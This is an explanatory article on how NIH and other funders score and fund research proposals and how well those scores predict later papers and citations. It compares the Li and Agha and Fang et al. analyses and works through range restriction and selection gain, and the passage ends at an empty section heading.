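# How well peer review of research proposals predicts results, and what that implies for judging research plans written by AI

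## How research proposals are reviewed and funded

In peer review of research proposals, experts judge a plan for research before a funder decides whether to pay for it. Government agencies and charities use it to allocate much of the funding for academic science. A scientist or team writes a proposal that states a question, explains why the answer would matter, describes the experiments or analyses that might supply it, and requests a budget, usually for several years. Other scientists in the field then read and rate the proposal. They have a plan, the applicant's record and perhaps some preliminary data to judge, whereas peer reviewers for journals read a finished study with its results.

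Researchers have studied this practice most closely at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main public funder of biomedical research. NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026) reports that the agency awarded $35.3 billion in grants that year and had more than 31,000 volunteer reviewers. US law requires two stages of review. First, a panel made up mostly of scientists from outside the government judges the application's merit. Then the advisory council of the institute that would fund the work, which includes both scientists and lay members, reviews the application. According to NIH, an application needs the support of both bodies to be recommended for funding.

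### From application to score

When a biologist applies for an R01, the standard NIH grant for a project that the investigator has devised, NIH's Center for Scientific Review sends the application to a suitable institute and to a study section, NIH's name for a review panel. Two kinds of official then handle the application. *Peer Review Process*, a guide from the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), describes their duties as largely separate. A scientific review officer recruits the reviewers and runs the panel's meeting. A program officer advises the applicant and later plays a leading part in the funding decision.

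The review officer gives the application to at least three members of the panel. Each of them writes a critique and enters a preliminary score for the project's overall impact, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). The scale runs from 1 to 9, and NIH's *Simplified Review Reviewer Guide to Evaluating Applications* (2025) labels 1 as exceptional, 5 as average and 9 as poor. Lower numbers are better throughout the NIH system.

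These preliminary scores determine which applications the panel discusses. Panels normally discuss only the better-rated half, and in 2026 most have discussed only about a third. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) extends this temporary measure because of a record number of applications. Applicants whose proposals are not discussed receive the written critiques but no final score, so for many proposals three people decide the outcome of the first stage.

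Our biologist's application does well enough to reach the meeting. The assigned reviewers explain their views, the panel discusses them, and the assigned reviewers may change their scores. Then every voting member scores the application, including the majority who wrote no critique. According to *Scoring & Summary Statements*, from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, members mark their scores privately and in whole numbers, but can see the assigned reviewers' scores as they do so. NIH averages the scores, rounds the average to one decimal place and multiplies it by ten, so an average of 1.34 becomes a final score of 13. The best possible score is 10 and the worst is 90.

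In a hypothetical panel of 25 members, fifteen give an application a 2, nine give it a 3, and one gives it a 6. The average is 2.52 and the final score is 25. If the last member had also given it a 2, the average would have been 2.36 and the score 24. That one-point difference can move a proposal ahead of several others, because the applications that panels discuss tend to fall in the better part of the scale, where several may share the same score.

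A score of 25 from a strict panel may indicate a stronger application than a 25 from a lenient one. Reviewers also tend to give better scores over time, which NIH staff call score creep. NIAID's *Questions and Answers Table of Contents* explains that NIH corrects for both by converting the scores of R01 applications into percentile scores. A percentile score ranks an application against those the same panel reviewed over three consecutive rounds, or about a year. If the panel reviewed 300 applications in that time and 30 scored better than the biologist's, hers is at roughly the 10th percentile.

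This ranking also includes the applications that the panel never discussed. NIH's *Comparison of Success Rates to Percentile Paylines*, an older guide for applicants, places them at the bottom. The 10th percentile therefore marks the top tenth of all the applications the panel received, but only about the top fifth of those it discussed. Many other kinds of application, including those for fellowships and small-business grants, get no percentile score.

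The same guide describes the scale NIH used before 2009, which matters because many of the grants in later research date from that time. Reviewers scored applications from 1.0 to 5.0 in steps of a tenth, and NIH multiplied the average by 100, so final scores ran from 100 (best) to 500 (worst). Percentile scores are roughly comparable across the two periods, but raw scores are not.

### What reviewers judge

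For most research project grants, NIH now asks reviewers whether the project should be done, whether it can be done well, and whether the people and resources to do it are in place. The criteria behind these questions are set out in NIH's *Simplified Peer Review Framework* and apply to applications due on or after January 25, 2025.

Reviewers first judge the project's importance. They consider whether it addresses a real gap in knowledge or would solve a serious problem, whether earlier work justifies the attempt, and whether it uses new concepts or methods. Novelty is not required, since a project that uses familiar methods may still be critically important to its field. The second criterion covers rigor and feasibility. Reviewers examine the controls, sample sizes and analysis plans, and consider whether the team could finish the work in the time proposed. Where success is uncertain, they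 weigh the uncertainty against the size of the possible advance. They score each of these two criteria from 1 to 9.

For the third criterion, the expertise of the investigators and the resources of their institution, reviewers state only whether these are sufficient for the work, and they must explain any gap. NIH used to ask for numerical scores here too, but dropped them to reduce the influence of the reputation of investigators and their institutions. Reviewers still consider the applicant when they set the overall score, and nothing stops reputation from affecting how they judge the other criteria.

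Reviewers judge the overall impact score separately rather than averaging the other scores. NIH defines overall impact as the likelihood that the project will exert "a sustained, powerful influence" on its field. Reviewers weigh the criteria as they see fit. For example, NIAID says they may rate research as exceptional if it is essential to moving a field forward, even if it is not innovative. Two reviewers could therefore agree about every strength and weakness of a proposal and still give it different overall scores. NIAID also warns applicants that unclear writing, typing errors and internal inconsistencies can hurt a score, so scores may partly reflect how a proposal is written rather than the research it describes.

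The criteria do not include how many papers or citations a project is likely to produce. In a webinar on its funding strategy, NIH described its aim as research that leads to improvements in health and does "not simply produce large numbers of papers". Papers serve that aim only indirectly. Citation counts also depend on things no reviewer would want to reward. A biologist in a crowded field will collect more citations than an equally good one in a small field. A careful trial that finds a common treatment useless could change what doctors do but receive only a modest number of citations. Reviewers must also weigh matters unrelated to a project's influence, such as the protection of human participants and the welfare of laboratory animals, both of which can change the overall score.

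An overall impact score is, by definition, a forecast. A reviewer who gives a project a 2 rather than a 5 is claiming that it is more likely to have a lasting influence on its field. Papers, citations and patents are imperfect evidence of that influence, but most attempts to check the forecasts rely on them because researchers can count them. When scores and citations don't match, the reviewers may have forecast badly, or they may have forecast something that citations don't measure.

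### From score to award

The institute's director decides which applications to fund, based on a list proposed by program staff. To make that list, the staff consider the panel's scores, percentile scores where they exist, and written critiques alongside the institute's priorities. The law also requires the advisory council to approve an application before it can receive an award. Under *Scoring System and Procedure* (2014), a manual for NIH review, a panel can stop an application from reaching the council by declaring that the application lacks substantial merit or raises serious ethical problems.

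For years about half of the institutes used a payline, the percentile score up to which they normally funded applications. NIAID explained its own practice using a payline at the 8th percentile. An R01 application at the 8th percentile or better would get a grant unless an administrative problem held it up. An application at the 9th percentile had no such assurance, even though the panel had rated it almost the same. Applications not too far past the payline entered what the institute called the "gray zone" and waited until the summer, when staff funded as many of them as the budget allowed.

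An institute set its payline at the rank where it expected its funds to run out, based on its budget, the number of applications it was likely to receive and the average cost of a grant. Some institutes set more than one payline. For fiscal year 2023, NIAID (2022) set interim R01 paylines at the 10th percentile for established investigators and the 14th for new ones, so a new investigator at the 12th percentile could win a grant while an established investigator with the same rank had to wait.

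Applicants often confused the payline with the success rate, which is the share of reviewed applications that receive an award. The older NIH guide discusses a complaint from an applicant who scored at the 17th percentile but got no award in a year when NIH expected to fund 19.5% of applications. A payline applied to only one institute, which had its own budget and commitments. The success rate covers many panels and institutes, and it counts an application and its revised version only once if both arrive in the same year.

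Institutes did not always follow their paylines. The National Cancer Institute had R01 paylines at the 10th and 17th percentiles in fiscal year 2024. NCI's *Number of RPG Awards* shows that 336 of the 1,224 new and competitively renewed research project grants that year were exceptions to its paylines, and that these received 34.4% of the money for such grants. Studies of funded NIH grants therefore reflect the choices of staff as well as those of reviewers. The role of staff has since grown, because NIH (2025) told its institutes to stop relying on paylines and to weigh scores together with their priorities and budgets.

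### Funders that work differently

Other funders use most of NIH's criteria but review proposals differently. Some rely on written reviews from outside specialists. The UK's research councils, for example, typically send a proposal to several specialists, who assess it separately and never meet. A panel then compares the competing proposals using those assessments. The specialists may know the subject better than anyone on the panel, but each of them sees only one proposal or a few, and one reviewer's "excellent" may be another's "good". Members of an NIH panel compare many applications in one sitting, but most of them are not specialists in the topic of any given one.

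Other funders report categories instead of the numerical scores that NIH reports. In August 2026, NIH proposed telling applicants and staff only whether an application was "most competitive", "competitive" or not discussed, and it named the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy and the Department of Agriculture as funders that already follow such practices. Broad categories leave more of the choice to staff, because there are no scores to rank the applications within a category.

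At some agencies, reviewers only advise. A program manager, an employee with a budget and a goal, uses their own judgment to select projects, steers them while they run and may stop them early. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, is the best-known example. The program manager still has to guess which plans will work, but is personally accountable for the guess and can correct it during the project.

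### Why the ranking matters

NIH funded 21.3% of applications for research project grants in fiscal year 2023, 18.5% in 2024, and 13.0% (8,161 of 62,592) in 2025. Paying for more grants in advance probably caused part of the 2025 drop, because it left NIH less money for new ones, but applications also rose by 12.9% in one year. More than 35,000 applications were already under review for the January 2027 council meetings before the small-business applications arrived.

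Panels usually discuss only the better half of applications. If NIH funds 13 of every 100 applications and panels discuss 50, then about three in four of the discussed applications are not funded, even if every award goes to one of them. Reviewers may be able to recognize a hopeless proposal, but that skill helps little here, because the decisions that matter are among proposals that experienced scientists have already found respectable. Choosing well among these depends on experts being able to rank plans before any results exist.

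A budget cut removes the least promising projects first only if reviewers can rank good proposals finely. Otherwise, the cut falls on strong and weak projects more or less alike, and the scientists who write and review applications spend much of their effort on distinctions that have little to do with what the research will yield. NIH now describes its own peer review scores as "estimates with imperfect discriminative ability", but that description doesn't specify how rough the ranking is.

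Companies choosing among laboratory projects and professors advising doctoral students on topics face the same difficulty as government agencies. They all have to commit time and money before the results are known. The question in each case is whether a competent judge can tell which of several research plans will succeed.

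## What it means for a score to predict, and how that is measured

Suppose a funder paid for a hundred projects ten years ago and now wants to know whether its reviewers judged them well. It can compare each project's score with a later result, such as the number of papers the project produced or how often other scientists cited those papers. This later result is called the outcome measure, and the predictive validity of the scores is how well they predict it. The same scores may predict citations fairly well and patents not at all, so the claim that peer review predicts results means little unless it specifies which results.

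### Correlation and AUC

Researchers usually report predictive validity as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means that outcomes rise with scores in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that there is no straight-line trend. At NIH, lower scores are better, so scores that predict citations well correlate negatively with them. Here, a positive correlation means that better scores went with better results.

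A standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely a set of values is spread. If the correlation is 0.30, projects that score one standard deviation better than the mean will have outcomes that are, on average, 0.30 standard deviations better than the mean. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in outcomes that the scores account for, which is 9% here. The other 91% comes from factors the scores don't reflect, including luck.

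When outcomes are divided into successes and failures, some studies report the area under the curve (AUC). This is the chance that a randomly drawn success has a better score than a randomly drawn failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two successful grants scored at the 4th and 12th percentiles and three failures at the 7th, 15th and 18th, there are six ways to pair a success with a failure. The success at the 4th percentile outranks all three failures and the one at the 12th outranks two, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

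To calculate an AUC, someone has to decide what counts as a success. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, set the cutoff at the median number of citations, so half of their grants counted as successes. With that cutoff, if scores and outcomes both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, a correlation of 0.30 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.64, and a correlation of 0.10 to about 0.55. Even with a correlation of 0.30, the failure would have the better score in more than a third of pairs made up of one success and one failure.

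### Range restriction

British medical schools choose students partly by their A-levels, the exams taken at the end of secondary school. In *Construct-level predictive validity of educational attainment and intellectual aptitude tests*, McManus, Dewberry and colleagues (2013) imagine that every admitted student has three A grades. The correlation between A-levels and performance at medical school would then be zero, because the grades would not vary. But this would not mean that an applicant with three E grades would have done equally well.

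Grants have a milder form of the same problem. Funders see results only for the projects they pay for, and most of those had good scores to begin with. The resulting loss of correlation is called range restriction, and statisticians have had a formula for it since Karl Pearson's work in 1903. Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues (2016), in *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, give the version that the psychologist Robert Thorndike made standard. Rearranged to run from the true correlation to the observed one, it is:

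r = ρu ÷ √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

Here ρ is the correlation among all applications, r is the correlation among the funded ones, and u is the standard deviation of scores among the funded applications divided by the standard deviation among all of them.

Suppose that ρ is 0.30 and a funder pays for the top 20% of applications. If scores follow a normal curve, u is 0.468, according to a table in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance* (Dunbar and Linn, 1991). The numerator is then 0.30 × 0.468, or 0.140, and the denominator is √(1 − 0.09 + 0.09 × 0.219), or 0.964. A researcher who can see only the funded projects will therefore observe a correlation of about 0.145, and the share of variation that the scores account for will fall from 9% to about 2%, even though the reviewers are as good as before.

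In real cases, the correlation can fall further than the formula predicts. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, cite a test that Thorndike developed for choosing trainee pilots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with finishing the training, but only 0.18 among the 13% of applicants with the best scores. The formula predicts a fall to about 0.34, so range restriction alone probably does not explain the whole drop. Chance may have contributed, and a pass-or-fail outcome does not fit the formula's assumptions well.

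Those assumptions are that outcomes rise in a straight line with scores and vary equally around that line. For grants, it matters a lot which type of score has this straight-line relation. Percentile scores spread applications evenly from 0 to 100 instead of bunching them in the middle, so the top 20% cover only a fifth of the range. If outcomes rose in a straight line with percentile scores, a true correlation of 0.30 across all applications would shrink to about 0.06 among the top 20%.

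Range restriction also affects some measures more than others. In Dunbar and Linn's example, the test that decides who gets in has a true correlation of 0.50 with later performance, and another test that plays no direct part in the decision has one of 0.45. Among the top 20%, the correlations fall to 0.26 and 0.32, so the test that predicts better appears to predict worse. A study of funded grants that compares panel scores with another predictor, such as applicants' earlier citation counts, could mislead in the same way, because the grants were chosen mostly by panel score.

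Researchers can reverse the formula to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. This requires knowing the spread of scores among all applicants, but at NIH half or more of the applications never get a final score. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* raises a similar objection to studies of hiring, which often have to guess the spread. Carretta and Ree (2021), in *Correction for Range Restriction*, argue that corrected figures are usually closer to the truth than raw ones, although they quote a critic who thought it safest not to correct.

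Whether to correct for the restricted range also depends on the decision. A funder deciding whether to have reviewers at all needs to know how well scores predict results across all applications, including the very weak ones. But when a funder is choosing between applications at the 8th and 14th percentiles, a weak correlation within that narrow band accurately describes how little the ranking helps, even if the reviewers would do well over the full range.

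### Unreliable scores and unreliable outcomes

Reliability is how far independent reviewers, or independent panels, give the same proposal the same score. It runs from 0, where the scores are pure noise, to 1, where every panel would agree. Outcome measures have a reliability too. Two equally influential projects can collect different numbers of citations because one appeared a month before a rival's paper and the other a month after. Noise on either side weakens the correlation:

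observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of outcome)

The true correlation in this formula is between the average score a proposal would get from an unlimited number of reviewers and an outcome free of luck. Suppose it is 0.50, and the reliability is 0.40 for scores and 0.60 for outcomes. The square root of 0.40 × 0.60 is 0.49, so the observed correlation among all applications would be about 0.24. If the funder supported only the top 20%, range restriction would reduce it to about 0.12. Scores would then account for between 1% and 2% of the variation in observed outcomes, compared with 25% if both measures were perfectly reliable and every application were funded.

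A study need not correct for both kinds of noise. Noise in the outcome hides some of the reviewers' skill, so correcting for it gives a fairer estimate of that skill. Noise in the scores is a fault of the review itself, and it remains in the scores a funder uses when it relies on one panel. Correcting for that noise shows only how much better the scores could predict if the funder used many more reviewers.

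The corrections can also overstate the correlation. Range restriction lowers the measured reliability of an outcome as well as its correlation with the scores, as *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* explains for ratings of employees. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.20 and the outcome's reliability is 0.50. Dividing by the square root of the reliability raises the correlation to 0.28, but a researcher who measured reliability only in a selected group and got 0.25 would raise it to 0.40. McManus and colleagues corrected for range restriction, unreliability and a ceiling on exam grades together, and the average correlation in their medical student data rose from 0.171 to 0.450, so more than half of the corrected figure depends on the corrections being right.

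### How funding changes the results

Following rejected applicants as well as funded ones is a way to avoid range restriction, but it makes the comparison unfair because the funded applicants have more money to do research. Suppose two proposals are equally good and a coin toss decides which one gets a grant. Five years later, the winner has hired two people and published eight papers, while the loser has published three on a cheaper project. The gap would look like evidence of good judgment, even though the winner was chosen by chance.

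*External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures* (Gallo and Glisson, 2018) reviewed 48 studies that compared review decisions with an external measure. Of the studies that included an unfunded comparison group, 91% found at least some predictive validity, compared with 71% of the studies without one. Some of the difference may exist because the grants themselves improved results, but comparisons with unfunded applicants also cover a wider range of quality, which makes reviewers' real skill easier to detect.

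Several of these studies compared what funded and unfunded applicants had published before the decision, when the money could not yet have affected their output. Most found that the funded group had the better record, usually by a small margin, and some found that the best rejected applicants were as good as those who were funded. This design removes the effect of funding, but it tests whether reviewers can recognize a good past record, which they can often read in the application. Another design, regression discontinuity, compares applicants just above and just below the funding line to estimate the effect of the money.

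Another way to get the missing outcomes is to study rejected work that exists anyway. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, followed 10,625 papers that a large machine-learning conference had rejected, many of which were later cited. But the reviewers were scoring finished papers, so their scores were not forecasts of research not yet done.

Even among funded grants, the project that produces the results may differ from the one the panel scored. Lindner and Nakamura found that NIH usually awarded less money and time than applicants requested, and that applicants with worse percentile scores got larger cuts and waited longer for their awards. They see this as a sign that staff and applicants negotiate, fixing weaknesses the reviewers found and dropping flawed experiments. If so, weaker proposals improved after the panel scored them, and the correlation between scores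 and results would understate the panel's skill. Fang and colleagues point out that late and reduced funding could also hold a project back, making grants with worse scores less productive for reasons unrelated to the panel's foresight. The correlation would then overstate the panel's skill, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

### Citations as the outcome

Most of this research measures results by counting papers and citations. Of the 48 studies that Gallo and Glisson reviewed, 69% used such counts, and only a quarter used more than one kind of outcome measure.

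Most projects get modest numbers of citations and a few get enormous ones. In the NIH data that Fang and colleagues used, the median grant led to about 128 citations, while predictions based on percentile scores had a typical error of about 600, which is only possible if some grants were cited thousands of times. The correlation in such data can depend heavily on how reviewers happened to score a handful of projects. Researchers often use logarithms or ranks to reduce the influence of extreme values. An AUC with a cut-off at the median ignores how far above the median a grant falls, so a grant with 130 citations counts as much as one with 13,000. This is a concern if a few breakthroughs account for most of the value of science.

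Fang and colleagues report that citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004. NIH became more selective over the same period, so newer grants tend to have both better percentile scores and more citations. Pooling old and new grants can therefore produce a correlation even if reviewers had no foresight. However, Fang and colleagues note that an earlier analysis of the same grants did not find that award year explained the relationship between scores and citations.

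Fame is harder to deal with. Scientists cite a paper more often if it appears in a prestigious journal or has many authors, and well-known researchers attract attention and money that make them even better known, a pattern sociologists call the Matthew effect. Reviewers usually know who the applicant is. If a famous name improves both the score and the later citation count, scores and citations will be correlated whether or not reviewers judged the science correctly. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests this may be why the very best-scored NIH grants are cited more than the rest.

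Lindner and Nakamura went further and argued that correlations between scores and citations among funded grants are not a valid test of peer review. Both worked at NIH's Center for Scientific Review, which runs most of the agency's review panels, so they had a stake in the answer. Their data were unusually complete, covering 39,337 applications for new R01 grants from 2007 and 2008, including the rejected ones.

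Their argument starts with which applications get funded. NIH funded 17.4% of these applications, and 97% of the funded ones were at the 30th percentile or better. About 15% of the grants were out-of-order awards, which went to applications that ranked below others left unfunded. This share ranged from 3% at the National Institute on Aging to 42% at the small center for complementary medicine. Between the 30th and 35th percentiles, NIH funded about one application in sixteen. Staff chose these applications after reading the critiques, presumably because they saw promise that the scores did not reflect. Funded grants with poor scores are therefore likely to be better than the typical application with the same score, which makes the scores look less informative than they are.

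Lindner and Nakamura object to using citations because scientists cite papers that help persuade readers, and these tend to report large, positive results. Small studies and selective reporting produce such results more easily than careful work does, and some findings with more than a thousand citations have failed to hold up. A reviewer who gives a flashy proposal a low score for weak controls may therefore be right about the science even if the resulting papers are highly cited. They also worried that judging grants by citations would encourage more small studies and selective reporting.

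In their view, a proper test would involve funding projects chosen at random from the full range of applications, running them without changes prompted by the review, and judging them by a measure that accounts for whether the findings are valid. They concluded that nobody had done this. A funder is unlikely to try it at any substantial scale, because it would mean spending public money on proposals that reviewers had called poor and withholding advice that might have improved them.

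The usual defense of counting papers and citations is practical. Fang and Casadevall (2016), in *Research Funding*, concede that there is no simple answer to what research should produce, but they treat papers and their citations as one measurable outcome. No other measure is available for tens of thousands of grants across every field. Patents are rare in much of basic science. Success in winning later grants depends on another round of peer review, so it partly measures whether reviewers agree with each other. Asking experts to judge the finished work comes closer to what funders want to know, but it takes a lot of expert time, and the judgments can also be unreliable or swayed by the researchers' fame.

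Lindner and Nakamura are right that these correlations cannot settle whether peer review predicts results, but their objections weaken some findings more than others. Range restriction and hand-picked awards mostly hide reviewers' skill, so a study that finds no correlation among funded grants does not show that reviewers cannot forecast. Neither problem can explain away a positive correlation, so critics need another explanation, such as applicants' fame, which a study can partly control for by comparing applicants with similar records. If no valid test exists, there is also no valid evidence that peer review predicts results, and Lindner and Nakamura acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated its predictive validity.

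### What a weak correlation buys

A correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in outcomes, which sounds close to useless. For a funder, a better question is how much the average funded project improves when scores decide instead of a random draw. If outcomes rise in a straight line with scores, the answer, in standard deviations of the outcome, is:

expected gain = correlation × selection intensity

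Selection intensity is how far the average score of the chosen applications lies above the average score of all applications, in standard deviations. It is about 1.75 when a funder takes the top 10% and scores follow a normal curve. If scores have a correlation of 0.2 with results, the chosen applications' results will average about 0.35 standard deviations above the average for all applications, a fifth of the gain from perfect prediction. This gain is proportional to the correlation, so the share of variation explained, which is the correlation squared, understates how useful weak scores are.

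If a funder has 1,000 applications and money for 100, a random draw would pick about 10 of the 100 projects that would have turned out best. Choosing by scores that have a correlation of 0.2 with outcomes would pick about 17, if scores and outcomes both follow a normal curve. That is a real improvement, but the funder would still miss about 83 of the best 100.

A more selective funder gains more from its scores but produces less evidence that they predict results. The table assumes a true correlation of 0.30 among all applications and uses the spreads that Dunbar and Linn calculated.

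| Share of applications funded | Correlation visible among funded projects | Gain over a random draw, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 20% | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 0.12 | 0.62 |

The gain formula requires the correlation among all applications. Multiplying the 0.13 correlation seen among only the top 10% by 1.75 would give an estimated gain of about 0.22 standard deviations, less than half the correct figure.

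How much the gain is worth depends on how much projects differ in value. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods* notes that in hiring, even a perfect test would be worth nothing if all applicants would perform equally well. Research projects seem to differ enormously. If the value of a project had a standard deviation of $2 million, a gain of 0.35 standard deviations would be worth $700,000 per grant, and the funder could weigh that against the time scientists spend writing and reviewing proposals.

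Most of the gain comes from avoiding the weaker applications. With a correlation of 0.2, funding the top 10% in strict order would gain 0.35 standard deviations over a random draw from all applications, and funding a random half of the top 20% would gain 0.28. If the straight-line assumption holds, ranking the applications within the top 20% therefore adds only about 0.07.

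## Scores and later output among funded grants

How much a funder gains by ranking proposals depends on how strongly scores correlate with results. Most studies of this correlation use NIH grants, because NIH keeps the scores and scientists name the grants that supported their papers. The two best-known analyses seem to contradict each other. In 2015, two economists concluded that NIH panels can recognize the proposals that will have the most influence. A year later, three microbiologists reanalyzed three-quarters of the same grants and concluded that the panels' scores were little better than a random ranking.

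### The case that scores predict results

The economists Li and Agha (2015; annotated for students in Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*) followed 137,215 R01 grants that NIH funded from 1980 through 2008. For each grant, they counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years of its approval and the citations those papers had received by 2013. They also counted patents that acknowledged the grant or cited one of its papers. The average percentile score was 14.2, with a standard deviation of about ten points.

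Li and Agha wanted to know whether reviewers learn anything from a proposal that an outsider could not learn from the applicant's résumé. If scientists at elite institutions usually produce highly cited work, a funder could appear to choose well by ranking institutions without reading the proposals. They therefore added controls in stages, so that each comparison was between applicants with more similar backgrounds. The table shows how results differ when a score is one standard deviation worse, such as the 14th percentile instead of the 4th.

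| What the comparison holds constant | Fewer publications | Fewer citations |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.6% | 18.6% |
| Panel, year and NIH institute | 8.8% | 19.6% |
| Also the applicant's publication record | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| Also degrees, experience, past grants, institution, gender and ethnicity | 7.3% | 14.8% |

Comparing grants from the same panel and year removes the citation advantage of older grants and crowded fields. With this comparison, the gap in publications between better- and worse-scored grants shrank by about two-fifths, so much of it had come from differences between fields and periods. The gap in citations grew slightly.

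Li and Agha next controlled for the applicant's record over the previous five years: the number of papers, the citations to them, and how many ranked among the most cited of their year. They counted only citations that existed when the panel met, so the control used only information the reviewers could have known. It reduced the citation gap by about a quarter, so the applicant's publication record did not account for most of what the scores predicted.

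The remaining controls account for other reasons an applicant might earn both a good score and many citations without having a better idea. Years since the doctorate are a proxy for experience, earlier NIH grants for skill at writing proposals, and the institution's rank for prestige and connections. None of these controls changed the estimates much, and Li and Agha concluded that prestige is not the main reason scores predict results.

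That is a reasonable inference, but the controls are rough. For example, they cannot account for an applicant's striking unpublished result. Such a result may justify a good score, but a reviewer who rewards it is partly judging work that already exists.

Scores predicted the most influential papers better than they predicted citations overall. With all the controls, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 16.0% fewer papers in the most cited 5% of their year, 19.1% fewer in the top 1% and 22.1% fewer in the top 0.1%. It was also associated with 14% fewer patents, which Li and Agha consider an underestimate because patents can take many years to appear. They argue that these results count against the common complaint that panels reward safe projects over ones that could transform a field. But they could study only grants that NIH had funded, and they acknowledge that they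 could not directly test whether panels reject the most promising proposals.

Most of the advantage was at the top of the scale. Grants near percentile 0 produced about 0.05 more papers in the top 0.1% by citations than grants near the 10th percentile with similar applicants and fields. That difference is as large as the average number of such papers per grant, about one for every twenty grants. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the difference was 0.0004. Better scores did not predict fewer weak papers. Better-scored grants produced slightly more papers in the bottom half for citations, and scores had no visible relation to the number in the bottom fifth.

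Supporters of peer review welcomed the findings. Pierre Azoulay, an MIT economist who had written another paper with Li but took no part in this one, called it the most important science policy paper in a long time. "[T]he NIH is doing a pretty good job," he said in The Scientist's *Study: Peer Review Predicts Success*.

### The same grants at the 20th percentile or better

Fang and colleagues obtained the data from Li and Richard Nakamura at NIH. They objected that the sample included many grants that would have no chance of funding today, some with scores beyond the 40th percentile. NIH institutes had seldom set their paylines above the 20th percentile, and some were near the 10th. They kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better and examined how well scores ranked those.

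Each additional percentile point was associated with 9.6 fewer citations and 0.13 fewer papers. The scores accounted for 0.78% of the variation in citations, a correlation of about 0.09. A random forest, a statistical model that does not assume a straight-line relation, raised this only to 0.98%. When Fang and colleagues split the grants at the median number of citations, the more cited half had an average percentile score of 9.2 and the less cited half 9.9. Using the scores to predict which half a grant fell in gave an AUC of 0.54, where 0.50 is equivalent to guessing.

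Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score (percentile 0), 334 (17%) produced no citations. The data cover only papers that named the grant within five years, so some of these projects may have published later or without acknowledging it. The 17% figure would also be more informative alongside the rate at other scores. For example, if 25% of grants at the 20th percentile had produced no citations, the risk would have been about a third lower for grants with a perfect score.

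Fang and colleagues argued that scores between the 3rd and 20th percentiles cannot separate more productive grants from less productive ones. Grants at the 2nd percentile or better had significantly more citations than every group with worse scores. From the 3rd percentile on, no group differed significantly from its neighbors.

Comparing adjacent percentiles, however, is a poor way to detect a gradual decline. If citations fall by 9.6 per point, grants at the 8th and 9th percentiles should differ by only about 10 citations on average. Each group contains roughly 5,000 grants, and citations vary by about 600 from grant to grant, so chance would typically move the difference between two groups by about 12. This comparison would therefore usually miss a steady decline from the 3rd to the 20th percentile. The overall correlation shows that any such decline predicts little about a single grant,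 but it does not show that the ranking in this range is random.

### Why both analyses can be right

The two teams found nearly the same relation but expressed it in different units. Grants in Li and Agha's sample received an average of 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. In their estimate without controls, a score one standard deviation worse went with 18.6% fewer citations, or about 54. That is about 0.09 standard deviations, which closely matches the correlation that Fang and colleagues found in their narrower group.

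A percentage change in average citations can be large even when scores poorly predict the result of any one grant. Suppose a funder replaced 1,000 grants at the 15th percentile with 1,000 at the 5th. If citations fall by 9.6 for each percentile point the score worsens, the new group would receive about 96,000 more citations, or 96 more per grant, about a third of the average grant's total. But if one grant were drawn at random from each group, the one with the better score would have more citations only slightly more than half the time.

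The extreme skew in citations does not explain why scores predict citations only weakly. The AUC of 0.54 is based on the median, so a few hugely cited grants do not affect it much, and it is close to what a correlation of 0.09 would produce if both measures were normally distributed.

How much a funder should rely on such a weak signal remains in dispute. A scientist who scored at the 12th percentile and lost to one at the 9th has good reason to doubt that the other project will turn out better. The funder has less reason to ignore the ranking, because small advantages add up over thousands of awards. Fang and colleagues conclude that reviewers could identify the top 20% and leave the choice within that group to chance or to the funder's priorities. Their data show that this would make any single decision only slightly less accurate, but would also lower average citations somewhat.

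### What the unfunded applications could change

A correlation of 0.09 among the top fifth of applications understates the correlation among all applications, because the top fifth covers only part of the range of scores (range restriction). The size of the error depends on how scores would relate to results outside the funded range, where there are no results to observe.

If both scores and outcomes follow normal curves, correcting for the restricted range of scores among funded grants raises the correlation from 0.09 to about 0.19. If citations instead keep falling by the same amount with each percentile point, the corrected correlation is about 0.41. Depending on the assumption, scores could therefore account for about 4% or about 17% of the variation in citations across all applications.

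The higher figure, a loss of 9.6 citations per percentile point, is hard to believe. Grants near the 10th percentile received roughly 300 citations on average. At that rate of decline, the average would reach zero a little past the 40th percentile and be negative for more than half of all applications. Citation counts can't be negative, so the decline must slow down somewhere.

The assumption that proposal quality is normally distributed is at least consistent with a slowing decline. On a normal curve, proposals at the 1st and 10th percentiles differ much more in quality than those at the 20th and 30th, because exceptional proposals are more thinly spread than ordinary ones. Li and Agha found roughly this shape, although for the most cited papers the curve flattened even faster than a normal curve would suggest.

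If the correlation is 0.19, a funder that funded the top-scoring tenth of applications would get projects about 0.33 standard deviations better than the average application. Part of that gain might come from choosing well-known applicants, since the correlation of 0.09 does not control for applicants' track records. The estimate also depends on the four-fifths of applications outside the range Fang and colleagues studied.

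### Smaller studies at single funders

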